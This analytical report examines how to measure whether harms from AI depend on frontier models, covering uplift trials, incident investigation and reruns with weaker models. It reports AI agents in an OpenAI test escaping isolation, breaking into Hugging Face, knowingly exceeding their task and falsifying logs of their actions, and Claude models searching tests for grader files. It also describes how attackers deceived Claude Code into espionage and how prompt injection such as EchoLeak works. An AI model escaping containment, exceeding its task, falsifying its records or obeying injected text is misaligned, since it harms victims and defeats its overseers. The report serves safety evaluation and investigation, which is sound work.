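The weaker model needs to be in the same trial as the stronger one. Sonnet 3.7's ratio was 2.1 in the acquisition trial Anthropic ran for that model's release, but 1.5 in the later acquisition trial with Opus 4. Different participants or grading could explain the difference. Dividing Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 by the earlier figure would suggest that it improved on Sonnet 3.7 by a factor of 1.2, while the comparison within one trial gives 1.7.

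Anthropic's threshold also can't be applied unchanged to frontier uplift. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so a ratio of 2.8 requires a score of 70 per cent. Sonnet 3.7's ratio implies a score of about 38 per cent, and with that as the baseline, even a perfect plan would reach a ratio of only 2.7.

A later Anthropic trial compared a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with Opus 4.6, the company's earlier and weaker model that people could buy. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that virology participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, about a third fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6. But if a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work, most participants would have failed with either model.

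The most recent trial has the right comparison arm but tests a different kind of model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model discussed earlier. Ten people without a scientific education used each model for five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Nine of the Beam participants and eight of the Kimi participants scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi participant scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

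Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample is small and the difference not significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion. It had no web-search arm, so it didn't measure the uplift from either model. And even if all ten people in a group fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 26 per cent. The result gives a little evidence that Beam adds no more than Kimi K3, and Reflection AI needed to know whether it did before publishing the weights.

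### What goes wrong

If people in the comparison group use AI they weren't assigned, the trial will tend to underestimate the uplift. In the three-arm example, suppose a quarter of the people assigned the widely available model secretly use the frontier model instead. Their arm's expected success rate rises from 40 to 43 per cent, and the measured frontier uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 9. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 480 people per arm instead of 270.

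Active Site blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported occasionally using AI to study, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. A comparison group without chatbots is also becoming less realistic. Anthropic said it chose web search to compare against "the most easily accessible alternative", which for many people is now a free chatbot.

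When one group in a trial has no AI, researchers can't hide who has it, so participants' expectations may affect their effort. Comparing two models can reduce this problem because everyone expects to use AI. Researchers can also hide which model each person has, as Reflection AI did by giving the models aliases.

Poor prompting is harder to correct. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to AI scored 25 per cent. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, despite four hours of training in using AI. Someone with months to practise might get much better results from the same model.

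Poor prompting could bias measured frontier uplift in either direction. If novices can't draw out the stronger model's extra ability, the gap between the two arms shrinks. But a stronger model may also be better at inferring what a confused user needs, which would make the gap wider for novices than for skilled users. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which each model does the task alone, which helps show whether the person or the model is the limiting factor.

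Safeguards can hide a model's capability in a trial. If a frontier model refuses half the questions and a downloaded model answers them all, the trial may show no frontier uplift even though the frontier model is far more capable. Refusals may partly explain Beam's lower score in the Beam trial. In a separate test, Beam refused 65 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36 per cent. Users of an open-weight model can learn to remove such refusals. Trials of capability should switch off the safeguards in both arms, while trials of the product as sold should leave them on. Safeguards may matter less than developers hope, since 90 per cent of the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

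A model might also recognise that it is in a test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. In Reflection AI's automated biology tests, several models discussed how the graders would probably score them. Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful. This is evidence that the models noticed the test, but they were trying to do well rather than holding back. Conversations with human participants contain fewer signs of a test, although dozens of similar requests about the same fictional scenario could still make a model suspicious. If a newer model recognises tests more often than an older one and underperforms as a result, the trial will underestimate frontier uplift.

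The proxy task in a trial is often easier than the real task. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, probably in secret. Because the proxy is easier, low success rates are fairly reassuring and high ones are less alarming than they look.

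An easy task may also fail to separate the models when measuring frontier uplift, because both help people enough to finish it. In one part of Zhang and colleagues' study, participants received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. Those with AI scored 53 per cent and those without scored 58. A task that is too hard can't separate the models either, as in the Beam trial, where 17 of 20 people scored zero.

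Scoring each step helps with hard tasks, because people who fail overall may still get further with one model than with another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a trial should record in detail how people use AI and take measurements throughout the procedure, instead of aiming for a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. Active Site's results support measuring throughout, since the AI group's advantage was clearer in the steps than in the final outcome. But a company deciding whether to release a model still needs a verdict, and it should choose in advance which measure will decide it.

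Researchers can also check whether a proxy predicts performance on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that results on the proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. Their more detailed protocol sets a much weaker minimum, a correlation of 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation, so a proxy that barely passed would be a poor predictor of performance on the task it stands for.

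Finally, the tested models are months old by the time the results appear. Active Site's last session was in August 2025, and its paper came out six months later. The AI arm also gained new models during the trial, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model versions, which makes a result easier to interpret but doesn't make it more current. Researchers could keep old trials useful by repeating the same task with last year's frontier model as this year's widely available arm.

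### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Because trials are slow, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Researchers would collect results from past trials and fit an equation of the form

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β shows how much the predicted uplift changes with that score. Developers would then run human trials as spot checks, and whenever the predicted uplift passed a set threshold.

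There are very few results to fit an equation to. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists nine evaluations, which cover different tasks, and several have no published ratio. An equation that uses several benchmarks could match those results almost perfectly and still predict the next one badly.

Benchmarks that are too easy would also hide differences in uplift between models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had quickly approached the maximum.

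High benchmark scores don't guarantee much uplift. All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI examined scored between 48 and 61 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, well above the 31 per cent reference score for experts. Yet nearly everyone who used two of them, Beam and Kimi K3, in the human trial scored zero. The contrast between Zhang and colleagues' study and Active Site's is a bigger problem for the proposal. Similar models with the same benchmark scores had very different effects on different tasks, so each kind of task would probably need its own equation.

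Human forecasters also did poorly. Before Active Site's results were known, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to connect capability scores to the harm a model would cause. They produced illustrative estimates for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited for a numerical estimate.

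Frontier uplift is even harder to predict, because it requires two predictions. Suppose an equation predicts success rates of 52 per cent with the frontier model and 40 per cent with the widely available one, each with an independent error of 10 points either way. The predicted difference is then 12 points, give or take 14. This estimate could help a developer choose which models to test in a trial, but it can't replace the trial.

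## Reconstructing which model did what

In a trial, researchers choose the task and decide who gets which model. After a real harm, an investigator has to work out what the task was and which parts of it the people, the model and the surrounding software each did. Until that is clear, nobody can sensibly rerun the incident with a weaker model.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method for investigating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a programming environment. The method borrows from fields like aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the pilot's last mistake. It sorts the causes into three kinds:

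- *System factors* are choices that developers made beforehand, such as the training data, the training methods, the standing instructions and the harness.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, and include the task, the tools and the information the agent had.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decisions or actions. The term doesn't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

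Suppose an agent opens a web page with hidden text instructing it to send the user's private data to a stranger, and it does so. Someone planted the text (a contextual factor), the harness failed to filter it (a system factor), and the agent treated it as a command (a cognitive error).

This scheme suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If a criminal asks an agent for a working attack and gets one, the only failure is that the agent complied. To judge whether the harm depended on frontier capabilities, the investigator also needs to know what the agent did well and how much help it had.

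| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model, version and settings | Which model to compare with the alternatives |
| Prompts and any outside material the model read | Whether the model worked out a step or someone told it how |
| Reasoning, answers and actions, with times | The order of events and the number of failed attempts |
| Harness code and logs | What the surrounding software did without the model |
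| Tools and permissions | Whether the model needed skill to get access or already had it |
| Safeguards in force, and what they blocked | Whether a filter failed or was switched off |
| Human actions | Who chose the target, checked the results and did the difficult parts |

Ezell and colleagues list most of these records and group them into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Human actions are the hardest to recover, because a person who fixes a failed attack by hand may leave nothing in the AI company's logs. Investigators need interviews, seized devices or the victim's records to reconstruct those actions.

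Prompts, reasoning and the details of a commercial system can be sensitive, so the paper recommends two levels of disclosure. A first report would give the exact model version, the tools, and a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete logs and share them if investigators ask. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the harness code and to the same model version, running in the same environment as during the incident.

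Logs may be deleted before anyone discovers the harm. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip in Philadelphia. If a customer had been running the model, the default retention period could have ended before anyone discovered the tip.

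Logged reasoning can reveal a false assumption or an explicit plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's answer. A plan in the reasoning log is much stronger evidence if the tool log shows that the model then carried it out.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens when these records are missing. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices don't show whether Copilot misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or correctly classified it as outside text and followed it anyway. A more capable model might well avoid the first mistake and still make the second.

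### What incident databases leave out

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor take their cases from news articles or voluntary reports, so they lack activity logs, system details and tool information. Investigators can use them to find cases but can rarely determine from them what a model contributed. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could give both the same labels.

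Adding more labels to the same news reports doesn't solve this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify incidents by severity, legal risk level, cause (which covers the stage at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it), and two levels of subject. As a check, two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, probably in part because the reports were incomplete. If experts reading the same reports agree this little on severity, they are unlikely to agree on whether an older model could have caused the harm.

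Developers have far better records of their own systems, but they have reasons not to publish what they find. Laws require developers to report some of this information to governments, but outside researchers usually don't receive it.

### Breaking an incident into steps

Once the records are available, the investigator can list the steps that led to the harm and identify whether each was performed by a person, the model, the harness or an ordinary program that the model started. The investigator then assesses how hard each step was. Useful signs are the number of failed attempts, the time a specialist would have needed, and whether an existing program or public guide would have been enough.

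Counting a model's actions is a poor way to judge whether an intrusion depended on a frontier model. Suppose the log contains 1,000 actions, of which the model performed 900. Of those 900, 880 were scans and password checks that old software does automatically. In the other 20, the model worked out why an attack had failed and repaired it. AI did 90 per cent of the work by this count, but the case for frontier dependence rests on those 20 actions, which are 2 per cent of the log. That case is strong if only two models in the world could have made the repair, and weak if a public guide explained it.

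A long series of easy steps can still be hard to complete. Suppose an attack takes 100 consecutive steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 37 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about 0.6 per cent. Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so the gap is usually smaller, but an investigator who marks every step "easy" could miss that only a frontier model was reliable enough to finish. The record should therefore show how long the model worked without help and how often a person had to intervene.

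### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. The attackers built a harness that split each operation into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

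Anthropic describes who did what in some detail. The last column of the table is a judgement based on that description.

| Step | Who did it | How hard it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and persuading Claude to help | People | Needed planning and deception, little from the model |
| Mapping the targets' networks | Claude, with little guidance | Routine for one target, harder for several at once |
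| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Claude, with human approval before the attack | Possibly the hardest step, depending on the weaknesses |
| Using stolen passwords to get further | Claude, with human approval for sensitive systems | Testing passwords is routine, choosing where to go next less so |
| Sorting stolen data | Claude, with human approval of what to take | Slow for people, probably manageable for many models |
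| Writing up the operation | Claude | Easy for many models |

The figure most people remember, that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, has more than one meaning even in Anthropic's own publications. The full report applies it to "tactical" work and separately puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of total effort. The shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign and estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation.

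The human share could be even smaller when measured by time. In one example from the Anthropic report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking and sorting data while a person spent five to twenty minutes. Those figures put the human share at about 1 to 14 per cent. They include time spent reviewing and approving Claude's work, but not time spent building the harness, which may have needed the most expertise. A share of hours is also a poor guide to who made the operation possible, because a brief contribution can be essential.

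Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic and outside experts agreed that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people. That makes Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns look premature, at least for the models of 2025.

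The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Their own software mainly connected those tools to Claude.

### What the critics doubted

Several security specialists thought the report showed much less than Anthropic said. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same intruder. In Information Age, the analyst Jeremy Kirk noted that the 13-page report lacked the usual contents of a threat intelligence report, and he wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets. But he accepted that AI would help attackers operate on a larger scale.

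Others doubted that the campaign was new or that the model could have performed so well. Beaumont tried to replicate the attack and concluded that it was no cause for panic. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". According to heise online, packages that let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools were already available but still needed a lot of human expertise.

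Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator who had taken up the story that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and so did Meta, but neither interest is evidence of whether the logs support the report.

The complaint about evidence is the strongest. Only Anthropic saw the logs, so outsiders can't check its account of how the work was divided or learn how difficult the exploited weaknesses were. The objection that the tools were old is weaker than it looks, because the interesting claim was that Claude chose which tool to use, read the results and decided what to try next. Tentler's doubt is harder to assess. The false identity and the small, harmless-looking tasks may explain why Claude complied, and its frequent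 fabrications suggest that it didn't work so smoothly for the attackers.

Request rates of several per second don't show on their own that the work needed AI, because ordinary scanners are faster than that. Anthropic treats these rates as proof that the system ran autonomously, but they only rule out a person typing each request. Better evidence would be a step where Claude adapted an attack to an unexpected result.

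The report supports the claim that AI was involved, if one trusts Anthropic's reading of its logs. It makes a decent case that the campaign needed some AI to reach so many targets with so few people, although a state agency could probably have carried out any one of the intrusions with human staff. It offers almost no evidence on whether the attackers needed a frontier model. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, and the report does not identify which Claude model was involved, although both Sonnet 4 and the stronger Opus 4.1 were available at the time. Anthropic considers it likely that the case reflects behaviour across frontier models. If so, the attackers could have used another company's frontier model instead of Claude, but this does not show whether an older or open-weight model would have been sufficient.

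### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

At first, nobody knew whose model was behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents compromised the company's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could say that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* notes. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two companies' cases on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this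 publicly on 21 July.

The model stayed unidentified for about nine days after the first compromise, and for four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but a victim's log shows what an intruder did and seldom which model did it. OpenAI had the model's identity and its reasoning, but hadn't connected them with a victim. The link came from comparing records, which showed that login credentials OpenAI found among the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

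OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents in a test and then decided the test could continue. Good records don't help much if nobody recognises what is in them.

### The released and unreleased models

OpenAI first attributed the intrusion to a combination of models that included the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told Fortune (2026) that the company had mentioned two models but had said only that the incident involved a combination. Later investigation found evidence of only those two in the attack on Hugging Face. A third model, also unreleased, took part in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which is a good reason to define what counts as part of an incident before assigning models to it.

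METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also calls the unreleased model the main driver and says it carried out the principal chain of steps. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face production server, but it used a method that had already worked for another agent, and the system blocked its attempts to go much further.

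The 95 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that the unreleased model was better at hacking or more inclined to do it. About 700 agents took part, so the split is roughly 665 to 35. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models and kept some of the numbers confidential. Here are two invented possibilities.

| Agents launched: unreleased model / GPT-5.6 Sol | Share that joined: unreleased model | Share that joined: GPT-5.6 Sol |
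|---|---|---|
| 19,000 / 1,000 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 / 10,000 | 6.65% | 0.35% |

In the first case the two models behaved alike, and in the second the unreleased one was nineteen times as likely to take part. The account of which model carried out the main steps is therefore better evidence of a difference between them than the number of participants.

Even that difference may not reflect skill. According to OpenAI, the unreleased model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained to be more persistent and better at working with other agents. An agent that tries for three days may succeed where an equally skilled one gives up after an hour. The agents also shared their discoveries, so some GPT-5.6 Sol agents had help from the stronger model. This makes the weaker model look more capable than it would have been alone, just as a trial's comparison group would look more capable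 if it borrowed the other group's AI.

All three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' scheme appear in this case. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods. The context included faulty isolation, switched-off safeguards and a test whose designers estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be broken in the intended way. The agents wrote in their logged reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined it anyway. The isolation, the safeguards and the impossible tasks would have been the same with a much weaker model. The frontier-specific question is whether such a model could have exploited them.

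### Epoch AI's argument from restricted access

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out the attack. The intrusion had used at least three previously unknown security flaws, and several independent tests had already shown that frontier models could find such flaws and combine attacks. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a realistic simulated company network.

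According to the same article, only restricted models had this level of ability. Customers could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the version OpenAI was testing, which lacked the filters against hacking. If the article is right, the intrusion depended on capabilities that were not widely available in July 2026, and it meets the definition of a frontier-specific harm.

This is a good argument, and probably the best available for this incident, but it is indirect. It uses scores on other tasks to draw a conclusion about an event that involved hundreds of cooperating agents. METR thinks the agents reached some goals together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Several hundred copies of a weaker model might likewise do better than that model's individual score suggests. Epoch AI also had no good results yet for Kimi K3, but that model does not belong in the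 baseline because it came out on 16 July, after the attack ended on 13 July.

The argument also doesn't support the narrower claim that the intrusion needed the unreleased model. Epoch AI counts GPT-5.6 Sol among the models with the necessary ability, so a test with GPT-5.6 Sol alone might have ended the same way. Finding out would require running each model separately under the original test conditions.

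### What the outside investigators could not run

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

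The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it left the investigators with a single event to study. They couldn't measure whether the unreleased model would do the same in nine runs out of ten or in one out of a hundred, so they had no rate to compare a weaker model's results with. Their seven agreed questions covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the influence of the test itself, but not whether another model could have done the same.

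METR estimates that its records cover slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant agent activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Investigators should therefore compare any log that an agent can alter with records kept somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

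There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. Using a different company's model for a second reading would be an easy improvement.

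OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting choices. The access was generous by industry standards, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

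### METR's call for independent investigations

In late July, shortly before this work began, METR set out what a full investigation should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the most serious cases or review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

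The investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for what in training led to the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Under the proposal, they would have considerably more access than METR received a few days later.

| Access that METR proposes | What it had in the Hugging Face case |
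|---|---|
| Running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | Most of the relevant transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origins in training were out of scope |
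| For the deepest studies, retraining without parts of the data | Nothing, for the same reason |

METR mainly wants to know why agents misbehave, which is a question of propensity more than capability. But the first two kinds of access would also help an investigator determine whether the harm depended on frontier capabilities. Anyone who can run the original model in a rebuilt and properly sealed environment can substitute an older one. OpenAI encrypted the main model and moved it to restricted storage, so this comparison may still be possible.

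A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests doing narrower ones first to give the public the basic facts sooner. That first stage should cover the exact model versions, the harness, the permissions and the state of the safeguards, because a company can usually supply these details quickly and they become harder to recover as systems change.

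## Rerunning the task with weaker models

In a *substitution test*, an investigator reruns a task or incident with a weaker model in place of the original. The investigator rebuilds the environment, seals it off from the outside world, and counts how often the weaker model reaches the same result. If it reaches it about as often as the original, the harm probably didn't depend on frontier capabilities.

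Investigators also have to rerun the original model on the rebuilt task, because its first success may have been partly luck. Suppose a frontier model broke into a server once, and an older model fails in all ten reruns. If the frontier model succeeds in only one of its own ten reruns, the difference could easily be chance, so the older model's failures are weak evidence that the break-in depended on frontier capabilities.

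It is easy to bias a rerun without meaning to. The investigator should:

- use only models that the actors could have used at the time, not least because a later one may have read about the incident in its training data;
- give no hints that depend on hindsight, such as which file contains the flaw;
- test the whole chain of steps that led to the harm, since a weaker model may manage all but one of them;
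- count false alarms as well as successes;
- match the harness and the budget, or report how they differed;
- repeat the runs often enough to estimate a rate.

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview produced at least seven public reruns, and nearly all broke more than one of these rules, which is partly why people drew opposite conclusions from them.

### The flaws behind the dispute

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model could find and exploit serious software flaws that people had missed for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The model also built a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help after the first prompt.

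The set-up can affect the results of any rerun. Mythos Preview could read the source code and run the program to test its guesses. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies then worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and another copy checked their reports.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A critic who finds the same flaw with a cheap model for $5 should therefore compare the cost of the whole search, not the cost of the successful run.

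Nobody outside the access programme could run Mythos Preview, just as the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not run the main model. The outside tests therefore compare a weaker model's success rate with a single known success by Mythos Preview. Anthropic also chose the flaws it showcased from those Mythos Preview had found, so the model's record on them is necessarily perfect, even though it might miss the OpenBSD flaw in most new attempts.

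### AISLE's test on isolated code

The most widely cited reply came within days from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight cheaper models a single prompt containing the function with the FreeBSD flaw and some context. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

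The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, fully recovered it, and another, Kimi K2, partly recovered it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well but classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. On 9 April Fort added a test of the broken and repaired versions. Every run on the broken code found the flaw, but 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code also reported one. Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

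Such a high rate of false alarms can make even a perfect detection rate of little use. Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed, and a model flags it along with 13 in 19 of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 685 functions to find the one real flaw, only about a third fewer than without the model. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired functions used here still look much like faulty ones. But the test with only broken code couldn't have revealed any false alarms.

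Fort acknowledges that the models had no tools, that some prompts contained hints, and that the test didn't cover end-to-end discovery or exploitation. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. His conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model suits a company that sells such a system, which is a reason to check the test but not to dismiss it.

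Others often claimed more for the test than he did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), an essay by a penetration tester, describes commentators citing the test as evidence against Anthropic's account, although it never showed that a cheap model could find the same flaws when searching a large codebase. One prominent expert who relied on the test apparently also advises AISLE.

### The same flaws with fewer hints

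Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test with fewer hints. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight runs on each of the two flaws, and no model fully identified either flaw in any of the 80 runs.

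Semgrep then narrowed the code to the faulty function. On OpenBSD, 3 of 40 runs correctly identified the whole flaw, and another listed all three parts of it but concluded that the code was safe. Most runs found two parts and missed what appears to be the one AISLE had told models to consider in its prompt.

The scoring also affected the result. A model had to explain how far the data could overrun the space reserved for it to get full marks on FreeBSD. No model did, even when given only the faulty function to read. However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained another part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs. Semgrep also reports conflicting results for DeepSeek R1 on that function. Its text lists five misses and three empty answers, while its tables credit the model with naming the function at least three times. An investigator can avoid such disputes by publishing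 the marking scheme before the first run.

An academic test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), held more of the conditions fixed. It ran three models three times on each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Every model got the file containing the flaw, the same tools and the same limits, including 15 minutes per stage. GPT-5.5 found the assigned flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE gave it only the relevant function, but it missed the flaw in all three attempts with the whole file.

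The models produced 53 candidate flaws, and only six matched the assigned one. Some of the others may have been real, but in most runs the models seem to have settled too early on a plausible candidate elsewhere in the file.

GPT-5.5 doesn't belong in a baseline for April 2026, because OpenAI released it after Anthropic's announcement. The technical identifier for "Claude Opus 4.7" includes a date in May 2025, which matches the much older Claude Opus 4. If the identifier is right, the score of 1 in 18 is little evidence of how Opus 4.7 would perform. The test also let the models only read the code, whereas Mythos Preview could run it.

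A better harness produced much better results. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first split the assigned file into parts, and separate agents then inspected each part. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. They also found a certificate flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. They only partly recovered flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

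| Tester | What the models received | Runs that fully found the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty function and a hint | 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | 3 of 40 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 |
| David and Gervais | The whole file and tools for reading code | 0 of 9 |
| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | The whole file, split up by the model | 0 of 3 |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | The whole file, split up by the model | 3 of 3 |

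Opus 4.6 failed in all eight of Semgrep's runs on the whole OpenBSD file and succeeded in all three of Vidoc's. If the harness made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 165 times. Differences in marking can't explain the split, because Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all of Semgrep's runs. An investigator who had seen only Semgrep's test would have concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the task.

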